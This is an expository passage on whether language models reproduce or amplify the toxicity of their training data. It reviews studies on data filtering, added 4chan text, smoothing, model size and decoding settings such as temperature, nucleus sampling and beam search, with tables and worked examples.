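*Scaling up* a model's training data does not seem to change its unprompted toxicity much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on four times as much text as Gopher. The text came from the same sources in slightly different proportions. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but the toxicity scores of 25,000 unprompted samples from each were nearly the same:

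| Model | Mean score | Median score | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, first measurement | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.223 |
| Gopher, measured again | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.230 |
| Chinchilla | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.238 |

Gopher's mean toxicity score rose by 0.006 between the two measurements, which is as large as the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the second. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* concludes that unprompted toxicity is largely independent of how well a model predicts text. It compares average scores rather than shares of toxic samples, so it gives no amplification ratio. Chinchilla's mean is below the mean of 0.098 for Gopher's training passages, but those passages were scored in the earlier measurement.

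### Newer models

Matched comparisons for newer models are hard to find, even though some developers now publish both their models and their training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a public web corpus, drew 4,096 samples from each using only a start symbol, and scored the samples with the open classifier Detoxify.

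Gao and colleagues compared models with each other rather than with DCLM, so their results do not show whether the models' output was more toxic than that corpus. They found that starting the text with Wikipedia's web address lowered the average toxicity score. The score fell more in a model trained with web addresses in front of its documents, but it also fell in one trained in the standard way.

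They took their test from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, who trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 1.95 million documents from the Pile. The model's unprompted samples had an average Detoxify score of 0.0141. Korbak and colleagues scored the training text with the same classifier, but they scored it sentence by sentence and scored each sample as a whole. Both teams also set the sampling temperature to 0.7 instead of 1, which made unlikely words rarer than nucleus sampling alone would.

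Most other recent studies use prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 on the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* also prompts its models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports that base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, but it also measured toxicity with prompts. The experiment would suit an unprompted test well because the researchers controlled the mix of training data. They would still need to score the 4chan posts for toxicity, since they treated the forum as almost completely toxic.

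Studies that prompt the model disagree about whether its output is more or less toxic than its training data. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-2's output was more toxic, but it compared WebText with GPT-2's responses to story prompts. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reported that GPT-2 models trained on RealToxicityPrompts produced toxic output 14.5% of the time, while 23% of the dataset was toxic.

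A fully open model such as OLMo would allow a better test. Researchers could score the text that follows each start symbol in its training data, then score unprompted samples of the same length drawn from the model's full distribution. If 0.8% of the training texts were toxic, they would need about 200,000 texts each from the corpus and the model to reliably detect a 10% relative difference.

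## Does pretraining learn rare hostile text at the right rate?

Training moves a model's toxicity rate towards that of its corpus, but this effect is weak for rare text, and no model fits its corpus exactly. When researchers changed the amount of toxic text in the training data, the toxicity of the output usually changed in the same direction, but by much less. Some toxic output remained even after they removed every document that a classifier labelled toxic.

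### Rare as a share, common as a count

Hostile text makes up a small share of a web corpus but a large number of documents. The version of C4 that Welbl and colleagues used has about 366 million documents, so a toxic share of 0.6% is about 2.2 million. Even a model trained on a fraction of C4 would process hundreds of thousands of toxic documents, which is plenty of evidence about how often hostile text occurs.

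Particular kinds of hostility can still be scarce. If one document in ten million abuses a certain small group, C4 has about 37 such documents. A model can't learn an accurate rate from so few, so how often it abuses that group will depend mostly on what it learned from abuse of other groups. Its overall toxicity rate could then be right while the share aimed at each group is wrong.

A concept's rarity in the training text may also affect how a model stores it. A model represents text as lists of numbers, and a feature such as hostility often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. When there are more features than numbers, some directions must overlap. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes a test of this in a tiny model that had four numbers to represent twelve features, each a short repeating sequence. Features with little training data overlapped more with other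 features, and the overlap shrank as their data increased.

If larger models behave the same way, a model trained on few hostile examples could associate hostility with something unrelated, such as slang, and get the rate wrong wherever slang occurs. The paper offers some support for this from models with about a billion parameters. Simple classifiers that used a model's internal activations recognised toxic text slightly more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan posts.

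### Smoothing

Training heavily penalizes a model for ruling out text that then appears, because its loss on a token approaches infinity as the probability it gave that token approaches zero. Most models go through their corpus about once, so nearly every training step uses new text that may contain something unexpected. A model therefore avoids very large losses by giving every token a little probability in every context.

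Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

The smoothing distribution gives each token in the vocabulary about the same probability. The weight λ is close to 1 and varies with the context.

Under this mixture, smoothing raises the rate of hostile words wherever their share of the vocabulary is larger than their share of the text, and lowers it elsewhere. The table shows an example in which 200 of a model's 50,000 tokens (0.4%) are hostile and λ is 0.99 everywhere. The middle row uses roughly the share of offensive words that Elazar and colleagues counted in OpenWebText, and the shares in the other two rows are invented.

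| Context | Hostile tokens in the corpus | Hostile tokens from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0% | 0.004% |
| Average web page | 0.046% | 0.049% |
| Forum quarrel | 5% | 4.95% |

The model's overall rate is only about 8% too high, but some of the hostility has moved into text that should have none. A 100-token recipe would have a 0.4% chance of containing a hostile token, although the true chance is zero.

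A stray token can also make the text after it worse. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. After it picked one word that didn't belong, the next context matched nothing in its training data, and the text turned into nonsense. A modern network handles unfamiliar contexts better, but a slur in the middle of a recipe might still make further hostile words more likely, because slurs in the corpus usually occur in hostile passages.

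Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture an idealised assumption. At λ = 0.99, about one token in a hundred would be random and the text would be visibly garbled, so good models probably smooth less than this. Most decoding methods cut off very unlikely tokens, so smoothing matters most when someone samples from the full distribution.

### A test on a language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a model's errors on rare text are hard to measure. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by using one model's output as an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and sampled new sentences from it. They could compute the exact probability of every sentence in this language, so they trained other models on the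 samples and compared those models' estimates with the true probabilities.

The new models, trained on a million sentences, gave most unseen sentences from the language too little probability. Any imperfect model has some shortfall on average, because the average gap between the true log probability and the model's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, which is the more informative result.

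As LeBrun and colleagues trained models on more data, up to 30 million sentences, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. The missing probability had not gone to common sentences. To find out where it had gone, the researchers applied up to 30 random edits to each of half a million test sentences, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models gave heavily edited sentences too much probability, which fits the smoothing account.

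These results don't imply that models write too little toxic text. Almost every long sentence is individually rare, whether civil or hostile, so both kinds lose probability to nonsense. The toxicity rate changes only if one kind loses a larger share of its probability than the other. If a model gave each well-formed toxic text 50% of its true probability and each well-formed civil text 60%, a true toxicity rate of 1% would become 0.83% among well-formed output.

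Weak evidence suggests that hostile text is harder to learn. The C4 model that Welbl and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.62 per token on toxic documents and 2.30 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1. This gap may only mean that toxic documents are less predictable, even for a perfect model. A comparison with a smaller model is more useful because it shows how much the loss fell with size. Going from 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.29 on toxic documents and 0.25 on the least toxic ones, so the smaller model may have been slightly further from a good fit on toxic text.

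### Repeated documents

A page that appears ten times in a corpus counts ten times in training. Suppose that 1% of the distinct documents in a corpus are toxic, and that each toxic document appears three times while every other document appears once. Then 2.9% of the documents the model trains on are toxic. If researchers removed the duplicates before measuring the base rate, they would calculate an amplification ratio of almost 3 even for a model that matched the toxicity rate of its training data exactly.

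After about five passes through the same million sentences, one of the models that LeBrun and colleagues tested gave those sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, but it still gave unseen sentences too little probability. A model trained on copies of an abusive message could therefore learn to repeat that message without learning how often people write new ones.

Longpre and colleagues removed near-duplicates from C4 and the Pile before training, which rules out most of this effect in their experiments. The effect's size is unknown because none of the experiments described below varied repetition separately from the amount of toxic text.

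### Removing toxic documents

The models that Welbl and colleagues trained on filtered C4 wrote less toxic text both with and without prompts. In the table, the unprompted results are rates for single samples, and the prompted results are the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

| Highest score allowed in C4 | Documents kept | Unprompted output rate | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Loss on toxic documents |
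|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.70% | 44% | 87% | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.38% | 28% | 63% | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.47% | 20% | 56% | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.16% | 17% | 41% | 3.52 |

The mildest filter removed every document that scored 0.5 or higher, but it cut unprompted toxic output by only a little under half. If output were proportional to the share of toxic documents, all three filters would have reduced it to zero. The additional documents removed by the stricter filters already counted as non-toxic, yet removing them lowered the prompted rates further. Scores are evidently informative about toxicity even well below the usual threshold.

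Only one model was trained at each limit, so chance differences between training runs could explain why the unprompted rate was higher at 0.1 than at 0.2.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. Under the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.90 on toxic documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic ones. It also rose more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and more on African American English than on the English associated with white Americans. Filtering can therefore lower the toxicity rate while changing which groups a model writes about and which dialects it can use.

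Longpre and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxic language. Accuracy on question-answering tests fell by an average of 2.0% when C4 was filtered at a threshold of 0.5, and by 2.7% at 0.3. Some of that loss may come from having less training text overall.

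Quality filters, by contrast, made models produce more toxic text, whether they removed the documents that a classifier rated low in quality or those it rated highest. The share of toxic documents can't easily explain both results. Quality filters also change the mix of registers, and a model trained on more fiction or more informal writing may produce toxic text in different situations.

### Training further on the best and worst documents

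Because training a model from scratch for every filter is expensive, Gehman and colleagues continued training the smallest GPT-2. They trained each version on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents, going through them three times. One version used the least toxic 2% of documents, with an average toxicity score of 0.02, and another used the most toxic 2%, with an average of 0.59. A third used a random sample with a label marking each document as toxic or non-toxic, and the researchers put the non-toxic label in front of its prompts.

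| Further training | Unprompted output rate | At least one toxic in 25, unprompted | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Least toxic documents | 0.4% | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Most toxic documents | 10.1% | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Random documents with labels | 1.2% | 26% | 44% | 84% |

The random sample serves as a rough control. Its small effect suggests that the changes in the other two versions came from the toxicity of the documents rather than from extra training. None of the three versions became much worse at predicting ordinary WebText pages.

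Nearly every document in the most toxic set counted as toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's original corpus. The toxic share of training documents therefore rose about 23-fold, while the unprompted output rate rose about sixfold. Much of the difference could come from comparing whole documents with 20-token outputs, because a toxic document contains many 20-token stretches that aren't toxic. The new documents were also few compared with the eight million in WebText, so the model kept much of what it had learned.

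That earlier learning may explain why the version trained on the least toxic documents still produced toxic text. Gehman and colleagues suggest that a model may memorise toxic passages, or that such passages may affect it more strongly than ordinary ones and be harder to unlearn. They didn't test either idea. Welbl and colleagues trained models from scratch without toxic documents, and these still produced some toxic text, so earlier learning can't be the whole explanation.

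### Adding 4chan

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports the most direct test of adding hostile text. The researchers trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, the 4chan text didn't replace any civil text, but models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

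The researchers tested the models with 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 social groups. The base models' toxicity rose as the 4chan share increased from 0% to 20%. They then tried several ways to detoxify the models. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to favour the better answer in a pair. Steering shifted the models' activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during generation, without further training.

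Each cell shows two toxicity scores from 0 to 100, the first on ToxiGen and the second on RealToxicityPrompts. The paper gives exact figures for the base and steered models only at 0% and 10%.

| 4chan share | Base model | Strong steering | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 / 31.2 | 19.8 / 13.3 | 39.3 / 28.0 | 38.9 / 29.7 |
| 5% | – | – | 38.4 / 26.2 | 33.9 / 19.9 |
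| 10% | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| 15% | – | – | 37.5 / 25.8 | 26.9 / 13.2 |
| 20% | – | – | 38.2 / 26.4 | 29.3 / 16.0 |

Adding 10% 4chan text raised the base model's score by about half on RealToxicityPrompts and by a fifth on ToxiGen. The corpus's toxic share rose far more. If only half of the 4chan text were toxic, the share would have risen about ninefold, from 0.6% to 5.5%. However, the two changes aren't directly comparable because the benchmark results are scores rather than rates.

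Prompts also hide part of the effect. Adding 4chan text makes hostile contexts more common in the corpus, but a test with fixed prompts measures only what the model writes in the contexts it is given. The model trained on C4 alone already continued many of these prompts in a toxic way. An unprompted test would probably have shown a steeper rise in toxicity.

After detoxification, the order reversed, and models trained on 10% 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained only on C4, whichever of the three methods the researchers used. They suggest that seeing more hostile examples gives a model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which later training or steering can suppress. The benefit began to shrink above about 10% 4chan text. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, but weak steering cut toxicity substantially with almost no rise in loss.

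This evidence comes from small models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, so the best share of toxic training text for a large model could be very different. But it does show that a base model's toxicity is a poor predictor of the finished model's toxicity.

### Labelling or rewriting toxic text

A model can also write less toxic text when the amount in its training data stays the same. Korbak and colleagues kept toxic sentences in the training data but marked each sentence as good or bad according to its toxicity score. When prompted with the "good" marker, the resulting model wrote much less toxic text than one trained in the standard way. It had learned a separate rate of toxicity for each marker, and the researchers used only the marker with the lower rate.

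Toxicity labels work better on some tests than on others. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tries the two labelling methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, one using numerical scores and the other a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. They lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. The labels that Gehman and colleagues added after pretraining also had little effect, perhaps because the model had only 150,000 documents to learn their meaning from.

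Another approach is to rewrite hostile passages. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, started with hateful statements about social groups. They had a language model write several new versions of each statement, using a small model trained on the hateful originals to identify words to avoid. They kept the version that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning.

Shao and colleagues then trained existing models further on the rewritten statements. For GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42% to 18% on ToxiGen prompts. This is limited evidence about pretraining, because the model had already learned from its original corpus. They also used the classifier Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to grade the output, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what Detoxify flags.

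Trhlik and colleagues train small models from scratch, so their experiments come closer to pretraining on cleaned text. But they measure how often a model prefers stereotypes, so their results don't show how often it produces toxic text.

### Why filtered models still write toxic text

A filter that judges whole documents leaves some hostile passages in place. If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied when Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, more than half of a typical C4 page went unchecked.

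A model can also assemble an insult from harmless parts. It may learn the word "stupid" from a page about a stupid mistake and the phrase "you are" from almost anywhere. It can then combine them without having seen a toxic document, if the context makes the combination likely. A toxic prompt provides such a context, which helps explain why the most strictly filtered model still had a 41% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

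Some of the remaining toxicity is classifier error. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, raters gave the unfiltered model an average toxicity score of about 0.1. The most strictly filtered model scored 0.02 with prompts in African American English and 0.04 with prompts in white-aligned English. The standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so both scores are compatible with no toxicity.

Such errors also make filtering look less effective than it is. Suppose the 0.16% unprompted rate in the most strictly filtered model is all error, and the other models have the same amount of error. The unfiltered model's true rate would then be about 0.54%, and the mildest filter would have cut it by 59% instead of 46%. Even then, removing every toxic document would have left about two fifths of the toxic output.

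### Removing whole sources

Evidence from finished models is harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's OPT models were trained on the Pile combined with social media text. OPT's developers found that their largest model continued prompts with toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and they suspected the social media text was the cause. But the two models were also trained on different web pages, with different filters and procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the social media text.

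Longpre and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a model on the Pile repeatedly, leaving out one kind of source each time. The last three columns show their toxicity scores for different prompts, with higher scores meaning more toxic output.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile removed | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Prompts about gender, race and religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 |
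| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 |
| Social sources | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 |

Removing the social sources lowered toxicity in response to toxic prompts and raised it in response to non-toxic ones. These sources were such a small part of the Pile that the result is weak evidence of what happens when developers add a large amount of social media text, as OPT's did.

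Removing books or OpenWeb lowered all three measures, and removing Wikipedia raised them. These directions fit how toxic each source is, but the sizes of the changes are doubtful. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, and the margins of error in the last column are between 0.6 and 0.8, larger than any change except perhaps the one for books. Wikipedia was 2.1% of the text, so removing it would raise the toxic share of the remainder by only about 2% in relative terms, yet toxicity on non-toxic prompts rose by 9%.

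The OpenWeb result has another possible cause. RealToxicityPrompts took its prompts from OpenWebText, so removing that kind of page also removes the training text most like the test prompts. The model may have become worse at continuing such prompts in their original style, whether or not that style is hostile.

### Do larger models learn more toxicity?

Larger models fit their training text better, so if small models give hostile text too little probability, toxicity should rise with model size until it approaches the rate in the training text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a test with 425,000 prompts from web text in 17 languages, reports that toxicity rises with size among base models.

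Other results don't show a consistent pattern. Without a prompt, the second-smallest GPT-2 was more toxic than the smallest, but Gehman and colleagues found almost no difference between the two with prompts. Among the Gopher models, unprompted toxicity changed little with size and was slightly lower in the largest ones.

The prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Larger models follow the tone and subject of a prompt more closely, so they may continue a hostile passage with more hostility and a civil one with less. Toxicity would then rise with size on prompts from hostile web pages but not in unprompted text. In some model families, larger models also train on more text, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and data.

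Toxicity can rise with model size even if models don't amplify the toxicity in their training text. Suppose the people who wrote the corpus continued a set of prompts with toxic text 10% of the time, a small model 6% and a large model 9%. The large model would be more toxic than the small one but closer to the human rate. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* and the Gopher results could both be correct if larger models better predict which contexts lead to hostile text but write about the same amount of it overall.

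## What do decoding settings do to rare hostile text?

A trained model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding method then picks one. Most decoding methods favour likely tokens. This makes insults rarer in civil contexts, and more common in hostile contexts where an insult may be the most likely next word, than the model's probabilities imply.

### Ways to choose a token

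Ancestral sampling picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so it leaves the model's toxicity rate unchanged. But it sometimes picks tokens that make no sense in context, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the text can then become incoherent.

Temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common without ruling any out. The network first computes a raw score z for each token, and the probability of token i at temperature T is

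p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j

At T = 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Using another temperature is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Low temperatures widen the relative gaps between tokens' probabilities, and high temperatures narrow them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that because the formula would divide by zero at T = 0, software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

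Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities and samples from them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which instead keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold p. The number of tokens kept therefore varies, and tends to range from one when the next word is obvious to about a thousand when many words would fit.

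Both methods truncate the distribution, which helps correct for the smoothing that training causes. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is one that could occur in real text. But truncation also discards words that people use only rarely. Even a perfect model, if its output were truncated, would therefore produce unexpected insults less often than they appear in its corpus.

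Beam search looks for a likely whole text instead of choosing one token at a time. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with possible next tokens, and keeps the extensions with the highest total probability. This favours stock phrases. Suppose a civil word has a probability of 0.45 and an insulting word has a probability of 0.40. Many words could follow the civil word, the most likely with a probability of 0.2, while the insulting word begins a stock phrase whose next word has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the civil word because it is more probable. Beam search with two partial texts compares the probabilities of the two-word sequences, 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 and 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, and picks the insult.

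Greedy decoding and beam search always give the same output for the same input, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Without a prompt, either method would produce the same text every time, so the output's toxicity rate could only be 0% or 100%. Measuring an unprompted rate therefore requires sampling.

### One setting, two contexts

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.02, and the last token is an insult. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.0625, 0.0169 and 0.0004, and then divides each result by their sum, 0.4398. This lowers the insult's probability from 2% to about 0.1%. A temperature of 1.5 instead raises it to about 5%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the insult, because the probabilities of the first three tokens already add up to 0.98.

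Now suppose the text so far is a quarrel, and the insult is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.55. The other three tokens have probabilities of 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07. The same temperature of 0.5 raises the insult's probability to about 0.78.

| Setting | Insult at 2% | Insult at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 2% | 55% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 78% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 5% | 45% |
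| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 69% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0% | 59% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

The effect on the overall rate depends on how often each context occurs. If 5% of contexts are hostile, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of insults from 4.7% to 4.0%. If 10% are hostile, it raises the share from 7.3% to 7.9%. The share stays the same when 7.6% of contexts are hostile.

Low temperature also changes where the insults occur. When 5% of contexts are hostile, those contexts account for 59% of the insults at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5, though the overall rate barely changes.

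Nucleus sampling strengthens likely insults less than lowering the temperature can. At p = 0.9, it discards at most a tenth of the probability, so rescaling can raise a remaining token's probability by no more than 11% at any one step, a limit that lowering the temperature doesn't have. In the example, nucleus sampling lowers the overall share of insults unless at least about a third of contexts are hostile.

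### What four tokens leave out

Decoding acts on single tokens, and people can usually be rude in several ways, so a low temperature strengthens hostility only when the model concentrates probability on a few hostile words. Suppose the 55% in the hostile context is divided among eleven insults at 5% each. At a temperature of 0.5, their combined share falls to 25%, because each insult is less likely than any of the civil words.

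Truncation can also fail to remove rare insults. Hundreds of nouns can follow "He was a", so an insult with a probability of 0.2% could still be inside the nucleus, whereas "much" may be the only word in the nucleus after "Thank you very".

Real vocabularies also contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong in any given context. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) describes a toy model with 10 proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones, each with a tiny probability. With the paper's raw scores, the improper tokens together have less than a tenth of the total probability at a temperature of 1 and about three quarters at 1.5. High temperature therefore produces mostly nonsense with some insults in it, and a classifier's scores for such text are hard to interpret.

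Many people combine temperature with truncation, and the order affects the result. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), the software that runs language models applies temperature first by default, so a high temperature lets more unlikely tokens survive truncation. In the civil example, nucleus sampling at 0.9 excludes the insult at temperatures up to about 2.4, but at 2.5 it gets through with a probability of 10%. If truncation came first, the insult would stay out at any temperature. With a real vocabulary, unlikely tokens can get through at much lower temperatures.

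### GPT-2 Large and CTRL

Based on the worked example, the same settings should have opposite effects on continuations of civil and hostile prompts. Xu and colleagues found this in an experiment with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and CTRL (1.6 billion). They used 5,000 story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model continued the prompts for up to 200 tokens under various temperatures, values of k and p, and beam sizes. Perspective scored the continuations without the prompts.

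On the story prompts, toxicity rose with temperature and with larger values of k. Raising p made little difference up to 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, but toxicity rose beyond those values. Xu and colleagues concluded that, in stories, toxic tokens are mostly in the least likely 10% of GPT-2 Large's distribution and the least likely 20% of CTRL's.

On the toxic prompts, these trends reversed, and settings that favoured likely tokens produced more toxic text. Beam search raised toxicity considerably, especially when it tracked more partial texts at once. One likely reason is that it keeps choosing probable phrases, and each hostile phrase makes further hostility more probable.

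Some of these effects are small, as the exact figures for three values of k show. The table's first two rows give GPT-2 Large's average toxicity scores under ordinary top-k sampling, and the last two give its scores under a detoxifying method the researchers designed.

| Prompts and method | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
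| Stories, detoxified | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.140 |
| Toxic prompts, detoxified | 0.261 | 0.237 | 0.242 |

The scores on toxic prompts fall as k grows, as expected. The story scores don't rise between k = 10 and k = 40, so any increase must come at larger values. Here, the type of prompt affects the scores far more than k does.

The detoxifying method used a second, smaller GPT-2 trained on 130,000 toxic texts generated by GPT-2 Large. At each step, the method took GPT-2 Large's ten most likely tokens and gave the highest probabilities to those that were least likely under the toxic model. This roughly halved the average toxicity score on toxic prompts, so even after a hostile prompt, the ten most likely tokens often include a civil way to continue. But it also roughly halved how often the output mentioned minority groups.

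Xu and colleagues recommend a p of 0.8 or 0.9, or a k between 20 and 40, for creative writing. These settings kept toxicity low on story prompts while avoiding much of the repetition that stricter settings cause.

### Did GPT-2 amplify WebText?

Xu and colleagues also claim that language models amplify the toxicity of their training text. They scored 5,000 WebText samples of up to 200 tokens, which averaged 0.133. Using the same classifier, number of texts and maximum length, they found that GPT-2 Large's stories averaged 0.216 at k = 10, about 1.6 times as high.

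However, WebText is mostly news and other web pages, while the model was writing stories, which tend to score higher for toxicity. GPT-2 could have matched the toxicity of human stories exactly and still exceeded the WebText average. WebText is also the wrong baseline for CTRL, which was trained on a different corpus.

A better baseline would be the stories people wrote in response to these same prompts, which Fan, Lewis and Dauphin published with the prompts in a 2018 dataset. If the first 200 tokens of those stories also averaged about 0.21, the evidence for amplification would disappear, whereas an average of 0.13 would make the claim much stronger.

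Xu and colleagues attribute the supposed amplification to a flat tail, meaning that GPT-2 gives rare tokens too much probability. They compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability GPT-2 gives it. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.96), but GPT-2's probabilities were more evenly spread. Smoothing could cause such a difference. But common words such as "the" dominate the correlation, and the graph shows only the 200 most frequent tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about insults. An average over all contexts also can't show whether the model puts insults in the wrong places.

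The results for k = 10 are stronger evidence against this explanation. The model could choose only from its ten most likely tokens, so the tail had no direct effect, yet the stories still scored well above WebText. A flat tail might add toxicity when sampling from the full distribution, but it can't account for this gap. The difference between stories and web pages is a simpler explanation, though the experiment didn't test it.

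### Whom the text is negative about

Decoding can change which groups a model writes negatively about. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter open model GPT-Neo with phrases such as "The man worked as" and with sentence openings from Wikipedia. They varied the group in the prompt and generated 100 texts per prompt at each of many decoding settings. One classifier checked each text for negative tone, and another checked it for low regard for the group.

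Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text. The correlation was above 0.83 for the constructed phrases and above 0.90 for the Wikipedia openings. With top-k sampling, the share of GPT-2's texts showing low regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%, depending only on k.

The size of the change varied by group. The table shows GPT-Neo's results at the lowest and highest values of p that Dhamala and colleagues tested.

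| Measure | Group | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts showing low regard | Christians | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Texts showing low regard | Atheists | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Negative words | Christians | 0.34% | 1.67% |
| Negative words | Atheists | 2.26% | 2.63% |

At p = 0.1, texts about atheists contained nearly seven times as many negative words as texts about Christians, compared with 1.6 times as many at p = 0.9. One possible reason, illustrated by the worked example, is that strict truncation removes negative words where they are unlikely but keeps them where they are among the most likely choices. It can therefore make output less negative overall while concentrating the negativity on fewer groups.

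A text can show negative regard without being toxic. One of GPT-2's texts at p = 0.2 said a woman worked as a prostitute and was arrested, which is demeaning but contains no insult. The researchers also tested nothing above p = 0.9 or a temperature of 0.9, so their results don't show what sampling from the full distribution would produce.

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found that changing the temperature could reverse whether prompts about women or men led to more toxic text. When GPT-2 wrote ten tokens after each prompt, its text was slightly more toxic for prompts about women at a temperature of 1, and more toxic for prompts about men at 0.6.

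They also tested the common practice of counting only the most toxic sample. Among 20 samples per prompt, the most toxic one scored 1.32 times as high on average for Hispanic and Latino Americans as for European Americans. The ratio fell to 1.05 when they used the ten most toxic samples. A worst-case score can therefore show a gap between groups that is nearly absent from the rest of the output.

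### Newer evidence

Recent models show the same contrast between civil and hostile contexts at very low temperatures. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested four pretrained models at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. The models wrote three 20-token continuations of each prompt. The neutral prompts were openings of Wikipedia sentences, and the hostile ones were a hard subset of RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

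| Model | Neutral prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.4% | 63.9% |

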